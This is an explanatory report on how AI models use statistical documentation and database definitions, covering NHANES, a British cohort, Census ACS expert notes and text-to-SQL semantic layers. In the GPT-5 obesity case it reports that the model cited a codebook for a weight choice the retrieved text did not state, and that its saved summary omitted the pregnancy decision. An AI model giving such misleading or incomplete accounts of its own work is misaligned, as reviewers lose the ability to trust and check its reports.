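Weights can also change what a study concludes. *Cross-Fitted Survey-Weighted TMLE with Design-Based Variance for Causal Machine Learning* (2026) includes four analyses of NHANES data. In one, an association that looked statistically significant disappeared when the weights were applied, and in another the weights changed only the size of the association.

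LongDA has no questions about standard errors or confidence intervals, which take further details of the survey's design to calculate. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can judge whether a difference is statistically significant. In the official obesity figures, 39.2% of men and 41.3% of women are obese, and the agency found no significant difference. A model could reproduce both percentages and wrongly tell a user that women are more likely to be obese.

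### How GPT-5 answered nine questions about obesity

Li and colleagues publish a full record of GPT-5 at work on one set of NHANES questions, which they count as a complete success. The record is useful because it shows each search and each piece of code:

1. GPT-5 reread the nine questions and the instructions, which told it not to rely on its own knowledge and always to consult the documentation.
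2. It searched the codebooks for BMXBMI, RIDAGEYR, RIAGENDR and DMDEDUC2, the exact names of the columns for BMI, age, sex and education. None of these names is in the questions, and GPT-5 had not yet opened a document. It also searched for "WTMEC", the beginning of the examination weight's name.
3. It found two possible weights in the demographics codebook and chose the examination weight, which was correct.
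4. It searched for "preg" to find out whether it should exclude pregnant women, and found a column with pregnancy status.
5. It searched the codebook for body measurements for the same word and calculated all nine answers in the same piece of code. The search result, that the file includes pregnant women, arrived together with the answers.
6. It returned the numbers without removing the pregnant women or mentioning them.

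The official publication, *Obesity and Severe Obesity Prevalence in Adults* (Emmerich, Fryar and colleagues, 2024), did exclude pregnant women, but this changes the figures very little.

| Measure | Official figure | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, all adults | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Obesity, ages 20 to 39 | 35.5% | 35.6% |
| Obesity, high school or less | 44.6% | 44.5% |
| Obesity, some college | 45.0% | 45.2% |
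| Severe obesity, ages 20 to 39 | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Severe obesity, ages 40 to 59 | 12.0% | 11.9% |

All the differences are well within LongDA's tolerance, and GPT-5's inclusion of pregnant women probably explains them. Including them was defensible, since the question was about adults aged 20 and over, and neither it nor the passages GPT-5 found contained an instruction to exclude anyone. Emmerich and colleagues chose to exclude pregnant women from their own analysis and said so in the publication, which the model was not allowed to see. Even complete documentation of a dataset may not include the choices behind an official figure.

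The same mistake could matter more in another analysis. If 5% of the people included don't belong there, and their rate is 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the result will be one point too high. It would still count as correct in LongDA, but one point could be a large error in a figure that people use to plan health services.

Someone who saw only GPT-5's nine answers could not have known that there was a choice about pregnancy. The full record shows the choice, but the summary that GPT-5 stored with the tool for saving code doesn't mention it and contains no code.

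### Knowing the column names in advance

Li and colleagues think GPT-5 did well partly because it already knew a lot about surveys and how they name their variables, so it could often guess a name before consulting the documentation. An analyst who has used NHANES for years would also go straight to BMXBMI, and looking up a guessed name is a sensible way to confirm it. In the obesity example, the codebook confirmed what each column meant.

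However, keyword searches mostly find what the model already expects. Across the whole test, GPT-5 made 1,704 keyword searches but opened pages directly only 46 times. It processed about 5.75 million input tokens for 30 sets of questions, or fewer than 200,000 per set, including the instructions and any repeated text. That is less than the average length of the documentation, so GPT-5 can't usually have read all of it and could easily have missed a warning under an unexpected heading.

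It can be hard to tell what guided a model's answer, as GPT-5's choice of weight shows. GPT-5 wrote in its notes that it was using the examination weight "per DEMO_L", the demographics codebook. But the passages its searches returned only name the two weights, state that the choice depends on the analysis and refer users to separate guidelines, which GPT-5 never opened. It may have inferred the rule from the weight's label or learned it in training. A reader of the note would reasonably think that the codebook specified which weight to use.

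If an agency improves its documentation and a model then answers correctly, the new documentation may have contributed little, because the model may already have known the survey from its training. The agency could then get much worse results with a new survey. Prior knowledge can also be out of date. For example, when the Current Population Survey split its code 0 for hours into three codes, a model that remembered only the old meaning would have misread the new files. LongDA doesn't test this because it uses a single release of each survey.

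In the paper's test without the keyword search tool, GPT-5's match rate fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. Access to the documents seems to matter, but GPT-5 could still open pages and retrieve passages by other means. A run with no documentation would show how much it could do from memory.

Another test would be to swap NHANES's codes for male (1) and female (2) in both the data file and the codebook. A model that followed the codebook would still report obesity rates of 39.2% for men and 41.3% for women, while one that relied on memory would reverse the two figures. The mistake would only just exceed LongDA's tolerance, since the figure for men would be off by 2.1 points and the permitted error is 1.96.

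### Preparing data from a British cohort study

Models had most of the searching done for them in the July 2026 study by Nixon and colleagues, because the relevant metadata was in the prompt, which averaged about 4,000 tokens. They had to write R code that turned raw files from Next Steps into data ready for research. Next Steps is a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. There were 20 tasks with 102 variables in total, and each model tried every task three times.

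Gemma 4 31B, the best model, produced 85.9% of the variables correctly and completed 75% of the tasks. Ministral 3 14B produced 52.6% of the variables correctly and completed 38.3% of the tasks. Its miscoded incomes made a real association disappear and created another that the correct data did not support. The income gap between two ethnic groups was £54 in the correct data, with a confidence interval that included zero, but £165 and clearly different from zero in Ministral's data.

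Completion rates varied far more between tasks than between models. The table shows the share of runs that completed each task, across the seven models that produced any output.

| Task | Types of operation needed | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 100% |
| Region | 6 | 100% |
| BMI | 3 | 95% |
| Parents' economic activity | 4 | 29% |
| Young person's education | 8 | 14% |
| Housing tenure | 7 | 0% |

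Nixon and colleagues point out that measures such as BMI and sex have much the same definition everywhere, so models know them from training, but they can learn this survey's categories of housing tenure only from the metadata. The number of operations doesn't fully explain the pattern. Language and parents' economic activity each need four types of operation, yet the models completed language in every run and parents' economic activity in fewer than a third. This fits the evidence from GPT-5's searches. Unfortunately, models seem to do best where they depend least on the documentation, although documentation is most necessary for definitions specific to one survey.

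Tasks with longer prompts had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.75). This doesn't mean the extra metadata did harm, because harder tasks need more metadata, and even the longest prompts had only about 13,000 tokens.

The main prompts explained how to derive each variable, for instance which answer to use when a person gave several over the years. With shorter prompts that listed only the required variables and categories, Gemma's share of correct variables fell from 85.9% to 61.4%. Missing-value codes accounted for part of the drop. Leaving missing values out of the comparison raised the two figures to 94.1% and 74.5%, which still left a gap of about 20 points.

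Some of this gap may reflect reasonable choices that differed from the researchers'. Nixon and colleagues suggest that better metadata may now improve results more than better models would. Their comparison supports the narrower claim that models do better when someone writes down the decisions as well as the meaning of the codes. A reviewer could also compare those written decisions with the model's script.

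### Choices that nobody wrote down

Newer models have the same difficulty when a decision is missing from the documents. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. The study used an international survey, and the agents had varying amounts of information about it.

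| What the agents had | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: same direction and significance | 69% | 78% |
| Methods: exact match | Under 1% | 1.1% |
| Methods, results and original code: exact match | 100% | 100% |

Alizadeh and colleagues traced the persistent mismatches they inspected mainly to gaps in the original paper. It didn't explain how its authors had treated 999,996, a code for "no answer" in the 1996 income column, or how they had grouped each year's education codes into three categories. It also didn't mention that they had filled in a self-employment value for people outside the labour force. The agents had to guess, and their guesses were reasonable but differed between runs, so the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000.

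As with the record counts in the General Social Survey, a reviewer could tell from a difference of that size that two analyses used different populations, even if the coefficients looked alike. She would still need the original code to find out why.

Tucker (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, also found that the two agents could reproduce a large share of published results when they had the data and code, and that memorised results were not the main reason. But running the original researchers' code is much easier than choosing variables and weights from a codebook, because the code already contains those decisions. Most people who use a survey to answer a new question won't have such code. An expert's short note that 999,996 means "no answer", or that the official obesity figures exclude pregnant women, could help them more than another few hundred pages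 of documentation.

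## A Census experiment with short expert notes on when data can be trusted

A model given every definition in a survey's documentation can still use a figure that is too uncertain to rely on. Webb (2026), in *Pragmatics*, gave a model 36 short expert notes on when data can be trusted and compared its answers with and without them. AI models scored the answers much higher with the notes. The notes also made more of the model's claims specific enough to check, although the gain was far smaller than a figure in the paper's draft suggests. No people took part, so the study can't show whether the notes would help anyone catch more errors.

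The notes cover the American Community Survey (ACS). Brock Webb works at the Census Bureau but built the software, the *Open Census MCP Server*, as an independent experiment that the bureau does not endorse. Most of the detail here comes from Webb's draft, *Pragmatics as Point-of-Decision Expert Judgment for Federal Statistical Data* (2026), and the project's working documents.

### Definitions and judgement

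Webb argues that models have already learned much of what agencies publish about their data. A model asked for the poverty rate in a small county can usually find the right variable and fetch the figure. But it may report the figure confidently even if the sample was too small to support it, and a user who isn't a statistician has no reason to doubt the answer.

Webb takes the name "pragmatics" from the philosopher Charles Morris, who in 1938 distinguished the form of signs (syntax), what they refer to (semantics) and how people use them in context (pragmatics). For the ACS variable B19013_001E, syntax covers the format in which the Census Bureau's API returns it, and semantics covers its meaning, median household income. Pragmatics includes the advice that in a county of 8,000 people, the figure may be too uncertain to compare from one year to the next. Such advice concerns fitness for use,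 which the federal data quality framework of 2020 already describes. Webb adds the step of sending the advice to the model with the data.

A language model extracted 5,233 facts and concepts from Census Bureau documents, software searched them for matters of data quality, and an expert selected and edited 34 notes. So most of the advice was already in the documents, and the hard part was finding it among thousands of other statements. This only partly supports the draft's description of judgement about when to trust data as something that experts know but documents rarely state.

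The other two notes required a conversation between the expert and an AI assistant. One is about cities that don't belong to any county, such as Alexandria, Virginia. Analysts need to know about these cities so they don't look for them in a county's total, but the extraction had produced nothing usable from the bureau's geography handbook.

### What a note contains

Each note has five parts. The table uses the note about the coefficient of variation, which measures an estimate's uncertainty relative to the estimate itself.

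| Part | Purpose | In this note |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One to three sentences of advice | Above 40%, an estimate is unreliable for most purposes |
| Degree of consensus | How firmly experts agree | Strong agreement with rare exceptions |
| Trigger words | Connect the note to the way people ask questions | A question about "small county poverty data" should lead to it |
| Links | Bring in related notes | How to read a margin of error; what a five-year figure covers |
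| Source reference | Allows a person to check the advice | Document, section and page |

The degree of consensus, which Webb calls latitude, has four levels. Most of the notes are at the second.

| Level | Notes | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | No reasonable expert disagrees | One-year ACS figures cover only areas with at least 65,000 people |
| Narrow | 21 | Strong agreement, rare exceptions | The 40% threshold |
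| Wide | 6 | Depends on the purpose | Five-year figures have smaller margins of error than one-year figures |
| Full | 1 | Background only | Which year's boundaries the ACS uses |

Codebooks seldom include this information, but it is useful to auditors. An auditor can treat a breach of the first kind of rule as an error, but should ask for a reason before objecting to a breach of the third. However, one expert assigned all the levels, so they are one person's estimate of how much the profession agrees.

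Webb says the notes are facts for the model to consider, not instructions. Some are closer to instructions, though, such as the one that begins "Never directly compare ACS 1-year estimates with 5-year estimates".

The model gets the notes through a fixed lookup:

1. It chooses topics from a list, such as "small_area" or "margin_of_error".
2. The server follows stored links from those topics to the notes.
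3. It returns the notes to the model, which then fetches the data.

The same topics always produce the same notes. Webb repeated the lookups for all 39 test questions twice and got identical results. An auditor with a saved list of topics and the same version of the notes could therefore reconstruct which advice the model received. As with Cantabular's queries, though, the model might choose different topics if asked the same question again.

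The lookup isn't very selective either. The model received an average of 21.8 of the 36 notes for each question, according to the *Numbers Registry* (2026), the project's catalogue of its results. The tool's description encourages this by advising the model to request more topics when in doubt.

### Checking whether a poverty rate is usable

Suppose the ACS puts a small county's poverty rate at 12%, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The ACS calculates its margins at the 90% confidence level, so the interval runs from 3% to 21%. Dividing the margin by 1.645 gives the standard error, and dividing that by the estimate gives the coefficient of variation:

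standard error = 9 / 1.645 = 5.5 points

coefficient of variation = 5.5 / 12 = 46%.

This is above 40%, so the note advises against relying on the figure for most purposes. The coefficient exceeds 40% whenever the margin is more than about two thirds of the estimate (0.4 × 1.645 = 0.66), so readers can compare those two numbers without calculating the coefficient. For a rate of 12%, the limit is a margin of 7.9 points.

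Applying the threshold still takes some judgement. If 12% of people are poor, 88% are not, and both figures come from the same survey answers and have the same margin of 9 points. But the coefficient of variation for the 88% figure is only 5.5 / 88 = 6%, so it easily passes the test that the poverty rate fails. A model that applied the rule mechanically could call the 88% figure reliable and let a user subtract it from 100 to get the poverty rate.

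A person checking the answer can repeat the calculation if it is included, as in "12%, with a margin of error of 9 points and a coefficient of variation of 46%, which is too high for most uses". The note also cites the source for the threshold, but the user sees that citation only if the model or the application passes it on.

A model can apply the expert notes correctly and still misread the data. In the *FCSM 2026 Talk Notes* (2026), Webb describes an early trial in which three Claude models received the same notes and the same question about poverty in a rural part of Owsley County, Kentucky. All three used the coefficient of variation and the 40% threshold. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a poverty rate of 24.6% for one census tract and later gave 33.3% for the same one. The figures came from different five-year periods, 2019–2023 and 2018–2022, and the model mentioned neither the change of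 period nor the discrepancy.

### One model under three conditions

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 39 questions about Census data. Fifteen were ordinary, such as the median rent in Denver. The other 24 were difficult in some way. A few named a place that could be in several states, some asked for figures that the ACS doesn't publish, and others were about areas with very few people. The model answered each question under three conditions.

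| Condition | What the model had |
|---|---|
| Data only | Tools for finding variables and fetching Census data |
| Passages | The same tools, plus five passages retrieved from 354 pages of Census Bureau documents |
| Notes | The same tools, plus the expert notes, mostly from the same pages |

Three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored the answers in pairs without being told which condition each came from. Each model scored every pair six times, three times in each order, for a total of 2,106 judgements. An answer could get 0, 1 or 2 on each of five qualities. The average score was 0.99 with data only, 1.14 with passages and 1.53 with notes.

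Webb reports the differences as Cohen's d, the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains across questions. Answers given with the notes scored an average of 0.539 points higher than answers given with data only, and the standard deviation was about 0.37, so d ≈ 1.44. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large.

| Quality | Notes against data only | Notes against passages | Passages against data only |
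|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of source | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Method | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Communication of uncertainty | 1.35 | 1.04 | 0.42 |
| Use of definitions | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Enough detail to reproduce the figure | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Overall | 1.44 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

The draft's main text uses different names for some of these and calls the fifth "harm avoidance". The table uses the scoring rubric's names, which the project's *Software Requirements Specification (SRS)* confirms. The difference matters because a large effect on harm avoidance would be evidence about safety, while a large effect on reproducibility is evidence about checking.

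The notes most improved how the model communicated uncertainty, which was Webb's purpose in writing them. They had a smaller effect on whether it chose the right source and method. This fits the argument that the model could already find the data. It also means that the overall effect of 1.44 does not represent a gain in accuracy of that size.

The notes added about nine cents to the cost of each question. Webb calculates that they gave 2.2 times as much improvement per extra dollar as the passages. That calculation includes only the cost of running the model, not the expert's time, which the project estimates at a few days for a set of this size. An agency that answers thousands of questions could easily recover the cost of that time, as long as the notes don't need constant revision.

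### Correct claims and checkable claims

A separate test looked at the individual claims in the answers. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted them and compared them with the figures that the Census tools had returned. The specification defines three measures:

- Fidelity is the share of all claims that match the returned data or follow from it by a correct calculation.
- Substantive fidelity is the same share after leaving out claims for which the checker found no source.
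- Auditability is the share of claims that are specific enough to check, after leaving out statements that aren't really claims.

The counts below, calculated from the registry's percentages, show that the passages did not make the model less accurate, although the final paper reports fidelity of 91.2% with notes and 74.6% with passages.

| | Data only | Passages | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims confirmed | 198 | 265 | 322 |
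| Claims found to be wrong | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Claims with no source | 55 | 87 | 30 |
| Fidelity | 78.3% | 74.6% | 91.2% |
| Substantive fidelity | 100% | 98.9% | 99.7% |

Nearly every claim that the checker could trace was correct in all three conditions. Only four were wrong in total, which is far too few to tell which kind of documentation made the model more accurate. The difference in fidelity came almost entirely from claims without a source.

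Even that comparison is slightly unfair to the passage condition, because the checker examined a wider range of claims there. It looked at claims about methods, definitions and recommendations as well as figures, and could compare them with the passages themselves. In the other two conditions, it looked mainly at figures. Broad recommendations are harder to trace than numbers, so the wider range may have lowered the score for passages.

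The test counts a claim as correct if it matches the data the model fetched, even if the user needed different data. During the Owsley County trial, a software fault returned figures for the whole county when a model requested one tract. If a model had copied such a figure accurately, the checker would have counted it as confirmed. The checker would also confirm an accurately copied figure for the wrong variable or year.

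The measure of auditability is closer to what a person needs. The draft reports 72.8% with notes and 8.1% without, but these figures come from a first run that Webb discarded. *ADR-011* (2026), Webb's record of that decision, explains that only the model with notes could fetch Census data in that run. The model with passages couldn't get the figures, so it sent users to the Census website in 33 of 39 answers. The gap in auditability therefore mostly reflects the difference in access to data.

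Webb repeated the experiment with the same data tools in every condition. The registry's valid figures are much lower.

| Claims that are | Data only | Passages | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific enough to check | 6.2% | 21.8% | 29.5% |
| Partly specific enough | 76.0% | 63.0% | 51.8% |
| Too vague to check | 17.8% | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| Number of claims | 242 | 257 | 278 |

This table corrects an apparent mistake in the registry, where the percentages add up to 84.4% for data only and 115.6% for passages. Swapping every figure except the first between the two conditions makes both totals 100%. Swapping only the first figures would also work, but the registry gives 6.2% for data only in two places, and the smaller number of claims fits the shorter answers in that condition. If only the first figures should be swapped, the notes would have raised auditability only from 21.8% to 29.5%.

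On the more likely reading, both kinds of documentation made the answers easier to check, and ordinary passages provided about two thirds of the gain. The notes added another 7.7 points, but some of that difference could be chance, since there were only 39 questions and several claims came from each answer. The share of claims too vague to check was slightly higher with the notes than in the other conditions. More than two thirds of the claims were still not specific enough for a full check, so a reader would often need more than the answer to verify them.

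With data only, just 6.2% of claims were specific enough to check, but a checker with the model's tool calls and the returned data could confirm 78.3% of claims. The claims in the two tests aren't identical, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, saving the tool calls seems to have helped verification more than any change in the documentation. A user who sees only the final text doesn't get this benefit.

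### Richer descriptions that are harder to tell apart

Webb has an explanation for why the passages helped less than the notes. A search by meaning turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The software retrieves the texts whose arrows point in nearly the same direction as the question's, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

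Survey documents repeat the same words, which makes their arrows point in more similar directions. In a simplified example with three dimensions, two descriptions with nothing in common are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their similarity is 0. Adding the same standard phrase to both might turn them into (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which have a similarity of 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. With twice as much shared text, they become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and the similarity rises to 4 / 5 = 0.8. It rises because the part that distinguishes each description, though unchanged, is a smaller share of the whole.

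*Semantic Smearing*, a summary of Webb's experiment, reports the effect for 2,500 Census variables. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, the average similarity between descriptions changed as follows.

| Description of the variable | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Label only | 0.479 |
| Label and the concept it measures | 0.430 |
| Longer description written by a language model | 0.627 |

With the longer descriptions, the embedding model's ability to separate variables from different groups fell by 63.7%. Using a larger model, RoBERTa-large, didn't solve the problem, as this ability fell by 86.5%.

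The table only partly supports the draft's conclusion that adding more text makes matters worse. Adding the name of the concept made the descriptions easier to tell apart. They became harder to tell apart when a language model added general wording that suited many variables. Agencies that use AI to expand their metadata should therefore test whether a search still finds the right variable afterwards, since even an accurate, complete and readable description can make a variable harder to find.

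The embedding experiment does less to explain the main results. It measured how similar the descriptions of variables were, but the model in the passages condition got sections of methodology reports that no language model had expanded. Webb used the same MiniLM model to search those sections, and similar wording may well have caused poor matches, but the experiment didn't count how often the search missed the right passage. The project also deliberately left the search on standard settings, and a better search might have closed part of the gap with the notes.

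### Other reasons the notes might have scored higher

Webb wanted the conditions to differ only in the form of the advice, but they also differed in how the model was told to use it. With notes, the prompt required the model to call the guidance tool first for every question, "no exceptions", and the model did so all 39 times. With passages, the instruction was to use the material "where applicable". The model also received the notes twice, because the server attaches relevant notes to each data reply. The software removed these attachments in the other two conditions.

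The wording of the prompt could matter a lot, because in NORC's tests of federal statistics, models often missed footnotes and warnings unless the prompt explicitly told them to look. Claude may have already known how to interpret a margin of error and only needed a reminder. A fourth condition with the data and one extra sentence, such as "Say whether the figure is reliable enough for this purpose", would have tested that with little extra work. The project's rules excluded such advice from the prompts to keep the conditions comparable, so the experiment can't distinguish whether Claude lacked the judgement or had it but wasn't asked to use it.

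The notes did not do better by being shorter, though they may contain better sentences. The draft also presents the result as a win for selection over volume, because 36 notes did better than 311 passages, but the model received only five passages for each question, about 16,000 characters. The guidance tool returned about the same amount of text in notes. In total, the model processed 39% more input with notes than with passages.

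Some of the notes also came from outside the documents available to the search. One lists the latest ACS releases as of December 2025, which can't have come from handbooks published in 2020 or a report from 2024. Another came from a handbook for a different survey, according to the registry. The note on ACS releases could have helped directly with two of the 39 questions, which asked for the "most recent" data, but it will become misleading unless somebody updates it.

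A further difficulty is that the notes, the questions and the scoring rubric cover much of the same ground.

| Test question | Relevant note | Fault listed in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| One-year figures for Sioux County, Nebraska | One-year figures exist only for areas with 65,000 people or more | Using one-year figures for smaller areas |
| How confident a journalist should be in Bozeman's numbers | How to get the standard error from the margin of error | Reading a 90% margin as a 95% margin |
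| Change in Philadelphia's median income from 2010 to 2022 | ACS figures describe a period, not a single date | Treating them as a snapshot |

Some overlap is inevitable, since all three reflect good statistical practice and a good rubric should account for margins of error. But a model that repeats its notes will score well here even if the advice doesn't change what the user does. The overlap may also explain why the notes had a larger effect on ordinary questions (d = 2.35) than on difficult ones (d = 1.14). Webb, who expected the opposite, takes this as evidence that the notes are useful in general. But the model may have earned points by adding caveats to its answers to ordinary questions, even though few people asking about median rent in Denver need an explanation of confidence levels.

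The effect on reproducibility is less open to this objection, because hardly any of the notes are about citing tables or variable codes. An answer still got full marks for giving the dataset, table, place and year. Answers produced with the notes scored higher on reproducibility than those produced with data only (d = 0.73), which is consistent with the rise in auditability.

The discarded first run gives another reason for caution about the scores. *RAG Ablation Findings* (2026) reports its results on the same scale from 0 to 2. The model with notes led overall, by 1.61 to 1.43, but it scored lower than the model with passages on data selection, by 1.58 to 1.80, although only the model with notes could fetch any data. Webb attributes the lower data selection score to the amount of information the passages supplied. The result also shows that an answer could score very well for selecting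 data without containing the figure the user wanted.

The AI judges may have favoured the answers with notes because they were 37% longer than those with passages, and AI judges often prefer longer answers. The project planned a check for this, but the published effects are not adjusted for length. The judges may also sometimes have guessed which condition an answer came from. *Expert Review Materials*, a plan for a later study with human experts, lists phrases to remove from the answers before the review, including "After consulting methodology guidance".

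Under that plan, experts would rank three anonymous answers to each of 20 questions by how much they would trust them for a real decision. This would be a good way to find out whether specialists agree with the AI judges, but a poor test of auditing, because the form is supposed to take about 20 minutes. Experts would have about 20 seconds for each of the 60 answers, which is barely enough time to divide a margin of error by 1.645 and too little to look up the table.

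## Business databases queried with and without written definitions

Companies have the same problem with their databases that statistical agencies have with surveys, and often have much less documentation. Written definitions can make a model's answers much more accurate, with three models improving by 17 to 23 percentage points in one 2026 test. But models often choose one reading of an ambiguous question without indicating the choice, and coding agents tend to follow a written rule even when it is out of date.

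### From a question to a query

An application that answers questions about a database usually gives the model the question and the schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the type of data in each column. The model may never see the data. It writes an SQL query, the database runs it, and the application shows the result, often without the query.

*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife in the US. A model used a description of the columns to write a short program that ranked species by the cost of the damage. Canada geese came first, with $15.4 million from 190 strikes. Anyone who reads the program can see that it counts an empty cost as zero, so the totals are too low if some reports left out real costs. If next year's file gave costs in thousands of dollars, the same program would run without an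 error but produce the wrong totals.

A schema leaves out much of what an analyst needs to know. The examples below come from a retail database that Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) used in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* and a payments database that Ye (2026) used in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*

| In the database | A natural reading | What it means there |
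|---|---|---|
| A column called "aci" | None, without the full name | Authorisation characteristics indicator |
| Promotion number 1 | A promotion | No discount |
| An empty field in a fee rule | Unknown | The rule applies to every value |
| Daily stock counts | Quantities to add up | The same stock, counted again each day |
| Two sales tables | Either could be right | "Sales" means online sales unless the question specifies otherwise |

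### Two totals for one month

An invented shop has this table of orders, and its owner asks a model, "What was our revenue in March?"

| Order | ord_dt | shp_dt | amt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 February | 2 March | $50 |
| 2 | 3 March | 5 March | $100 |
| 3 | 20 March | 22 March | $200 |
| 4 | 30 March | 2 April | $400 |

The model can guess that "ord_dt" is the order date, "shp_dt" the shipping date and "amt" the amount. It might then write this query:

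```
SELECT SUM(amt) FROM orders
WHERE ord_dt BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'
```

This query adds up orders 2, 3 and 4 and returns $700. Replacing "ord_dt" with "shp_dt" adds up orders 1, 2 and 3 and returns $350. Both queries are valid SQL and both totals are plausible. The table doesn't show which total is the revenue, so a written definition is needed. If the definition is "Revenue counts in the month when the goods ship," the answer is $350.

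One definition may not be enough. If the table also had a status column where 7 meant "returned", and order 3 had that code, the shop might want to leave that order out and report $150.

An answer of "$700, by order date" would let the owner spot the mistake by comparing it with the shop's definition, without reading SQL.

### Three models with and without a document of definitions

Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 questions about Microsoft's sample database for a fictional retailer, which has 25 tables. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the schema and once with a document of about 9,000 characters added. The document, which an analyst wrote by hand, covered which table to use for which question, formulas for measures such as the return rate, the meaning of odd codes, and default readings of ambiguous terms. The models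 had one attempt at each query and could not see its result.

Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the results with those of a reference query. One reference query needed too much memory to run, which left 99 questions. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Correct with schema only | Correct with definitions | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
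| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% (40.8–60.1) | 67.7% (58.0–76.1) | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% (37.0–56.2) | 68.7% (59.0–77.0) | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% (36.0–55.2) | 68.7% (59.0–77.0) | 27 | 4 |

The gain is statistically significant for every model, and it is much larger than the differences between models. With the definitions, the models also got four to eight questions wrong that they had answered correctly without them. Some of these errors may be random, since each model answered each question only once per condition.

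On average, the definitions cut errors by about 40%, from 52.5% of answers to 31.6%. By the earlier formula for uncaught errors, users who then stopped checking altogether would still miss fewer errors than before, unless their checks had been catching more than 40% of them. But almost a third of the answers they relied on would be wrong.

Most of the gains came from avoiding a few kinds of mistake. Without the document, models used the wrong sales table, made up their own formulas, or treated codes as ordinary values. They often added up the daily stock counts, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. They also calculated "last quarter" from today's date and got empty results, because the data end in December 2009.

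Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that nothing in the output warns the user about these mistakes. That is true of the wrong sales table, but an empty result probably would warn the user, and a shop manager would surely question a stock figure 1,000 times too high. So the definitions corrected some errors that a person could have caught anyway. The paper doesn't measure how many wrong answers looked normal, with or without the document.

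Most of the remaining errors were in questions that needed percentiles, correlations or complicated query structures, which the document did not cover. A few questions were ambiguous, and the model's interpretation differed from the reference.

The accuracy figures also depend on what counts as correct. If the reference query uses online sales, a model that reports sales from all channels is marked wrong, even though the question didn't specify a channel. The document contained this convention, so part of the gain comes from giving the model the same conventions as the answer key. This is a fair test of whether a company's definitions reach the model, but a weaker test of the model's reasoning. It also gives no credit to a model that states a different reading clearly enough for the user to correct it.

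### Who ran the tests

Both authors work at Cube, which makes semantic-layer software and uses the result in its marketing. Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* advises companies to treat the matter as "an architecture decision, not a model choice". The questions and code are public, which makes the study easier to check. However, the analyst who wrote the document had seen the dataset and may have seen early versions of the questions, since the paper says only that the questions were not yet final.

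The study also tested a plain document rather than the kind of product Cube sells, which converts a request into SQL through fixed rules. Rumiantsau and Fokeev suggest such software would do at least as well, but they didn't test it. They mention an internal trial in which an agent that looked up equivalent information with tools did no better than a model given only the schema.

dbt Labs, another maker of semantic layers, ran its own comparison. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* has only 11 questions, all about insurance. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev's summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 90.0% to 98.2% with the semantic layer and GPT-5.3-Codex from 84.1% to 100%. The more useful finding for oversight is in how the two methods failed. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, found that the semantic layer usually failed by refusing to answer, while direct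 SQL gave confident wrong numbers. A user can see a refusal without checking anything.

Ye, an independent researcher, ran a more informative test with no company's product at stake, although it used an open-source library that Ye appears to maintain. The questions came from DABStep, a public test about card payments, and most of the hard ones concerned fees. Ye tested four models under four conditions. In two conditions, the model had tools to look up individual definitions, but in one of these Ye had emptied every definition. Comparing the two shows how much the definitions help beyond the tools themselves.

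| Share of hard questions correct | GLM 5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 13.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 37.0% |
| Lookup tools, empty definitions | 19.3% | 22.6% | 38.0% | 51.2% |
| Whole manual in the prompt | 22.9% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 50.3% |
| Lookup tools, full definitions | 55.1% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

Filling in the definitions raised every model's score by 26 to 36 points, so the text itself accounted for most of the improvement. Pasting the whole manual into the prompt helped much less, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained almost nothing from it. DABStep's organisers graded GLM's answers in two of the conditions against their hidden answers and found a similar gap, with GLM scoring 51.9% with the definitions and 18.8% with the manual.

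One question was about the average fee on a €50 credit transaction. In the manual, an empty field in a fee rule means the rule applies to every value. With lookup tools, the model applied this definition and got the correct answer, 0.352294. With the manual in the prompt, it left out the rules with empty fields and got 0.353053, the same answer as with no documentation. The error is about 0.2%, too small for anyone to notice. An auditor who knew only that the manual was in the prompt might assume the model had used it, and the matching answer from the run without documentation could look like confirmation.

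The comparison with the manual isn't quite even, because the looked-up definitions also settled points that the manual left open. In some columns of the fee table, an empty list means the same as an empty field, a rule the manual doesn't include. Ye calculated that reversing this one interpretation would change 87 of 97 answers. The definitions mark such decisions with the word "INTERPRETATION". This is good practice for documentation in general, because it shows reviewers where the writer made a choice that did not come from the source.

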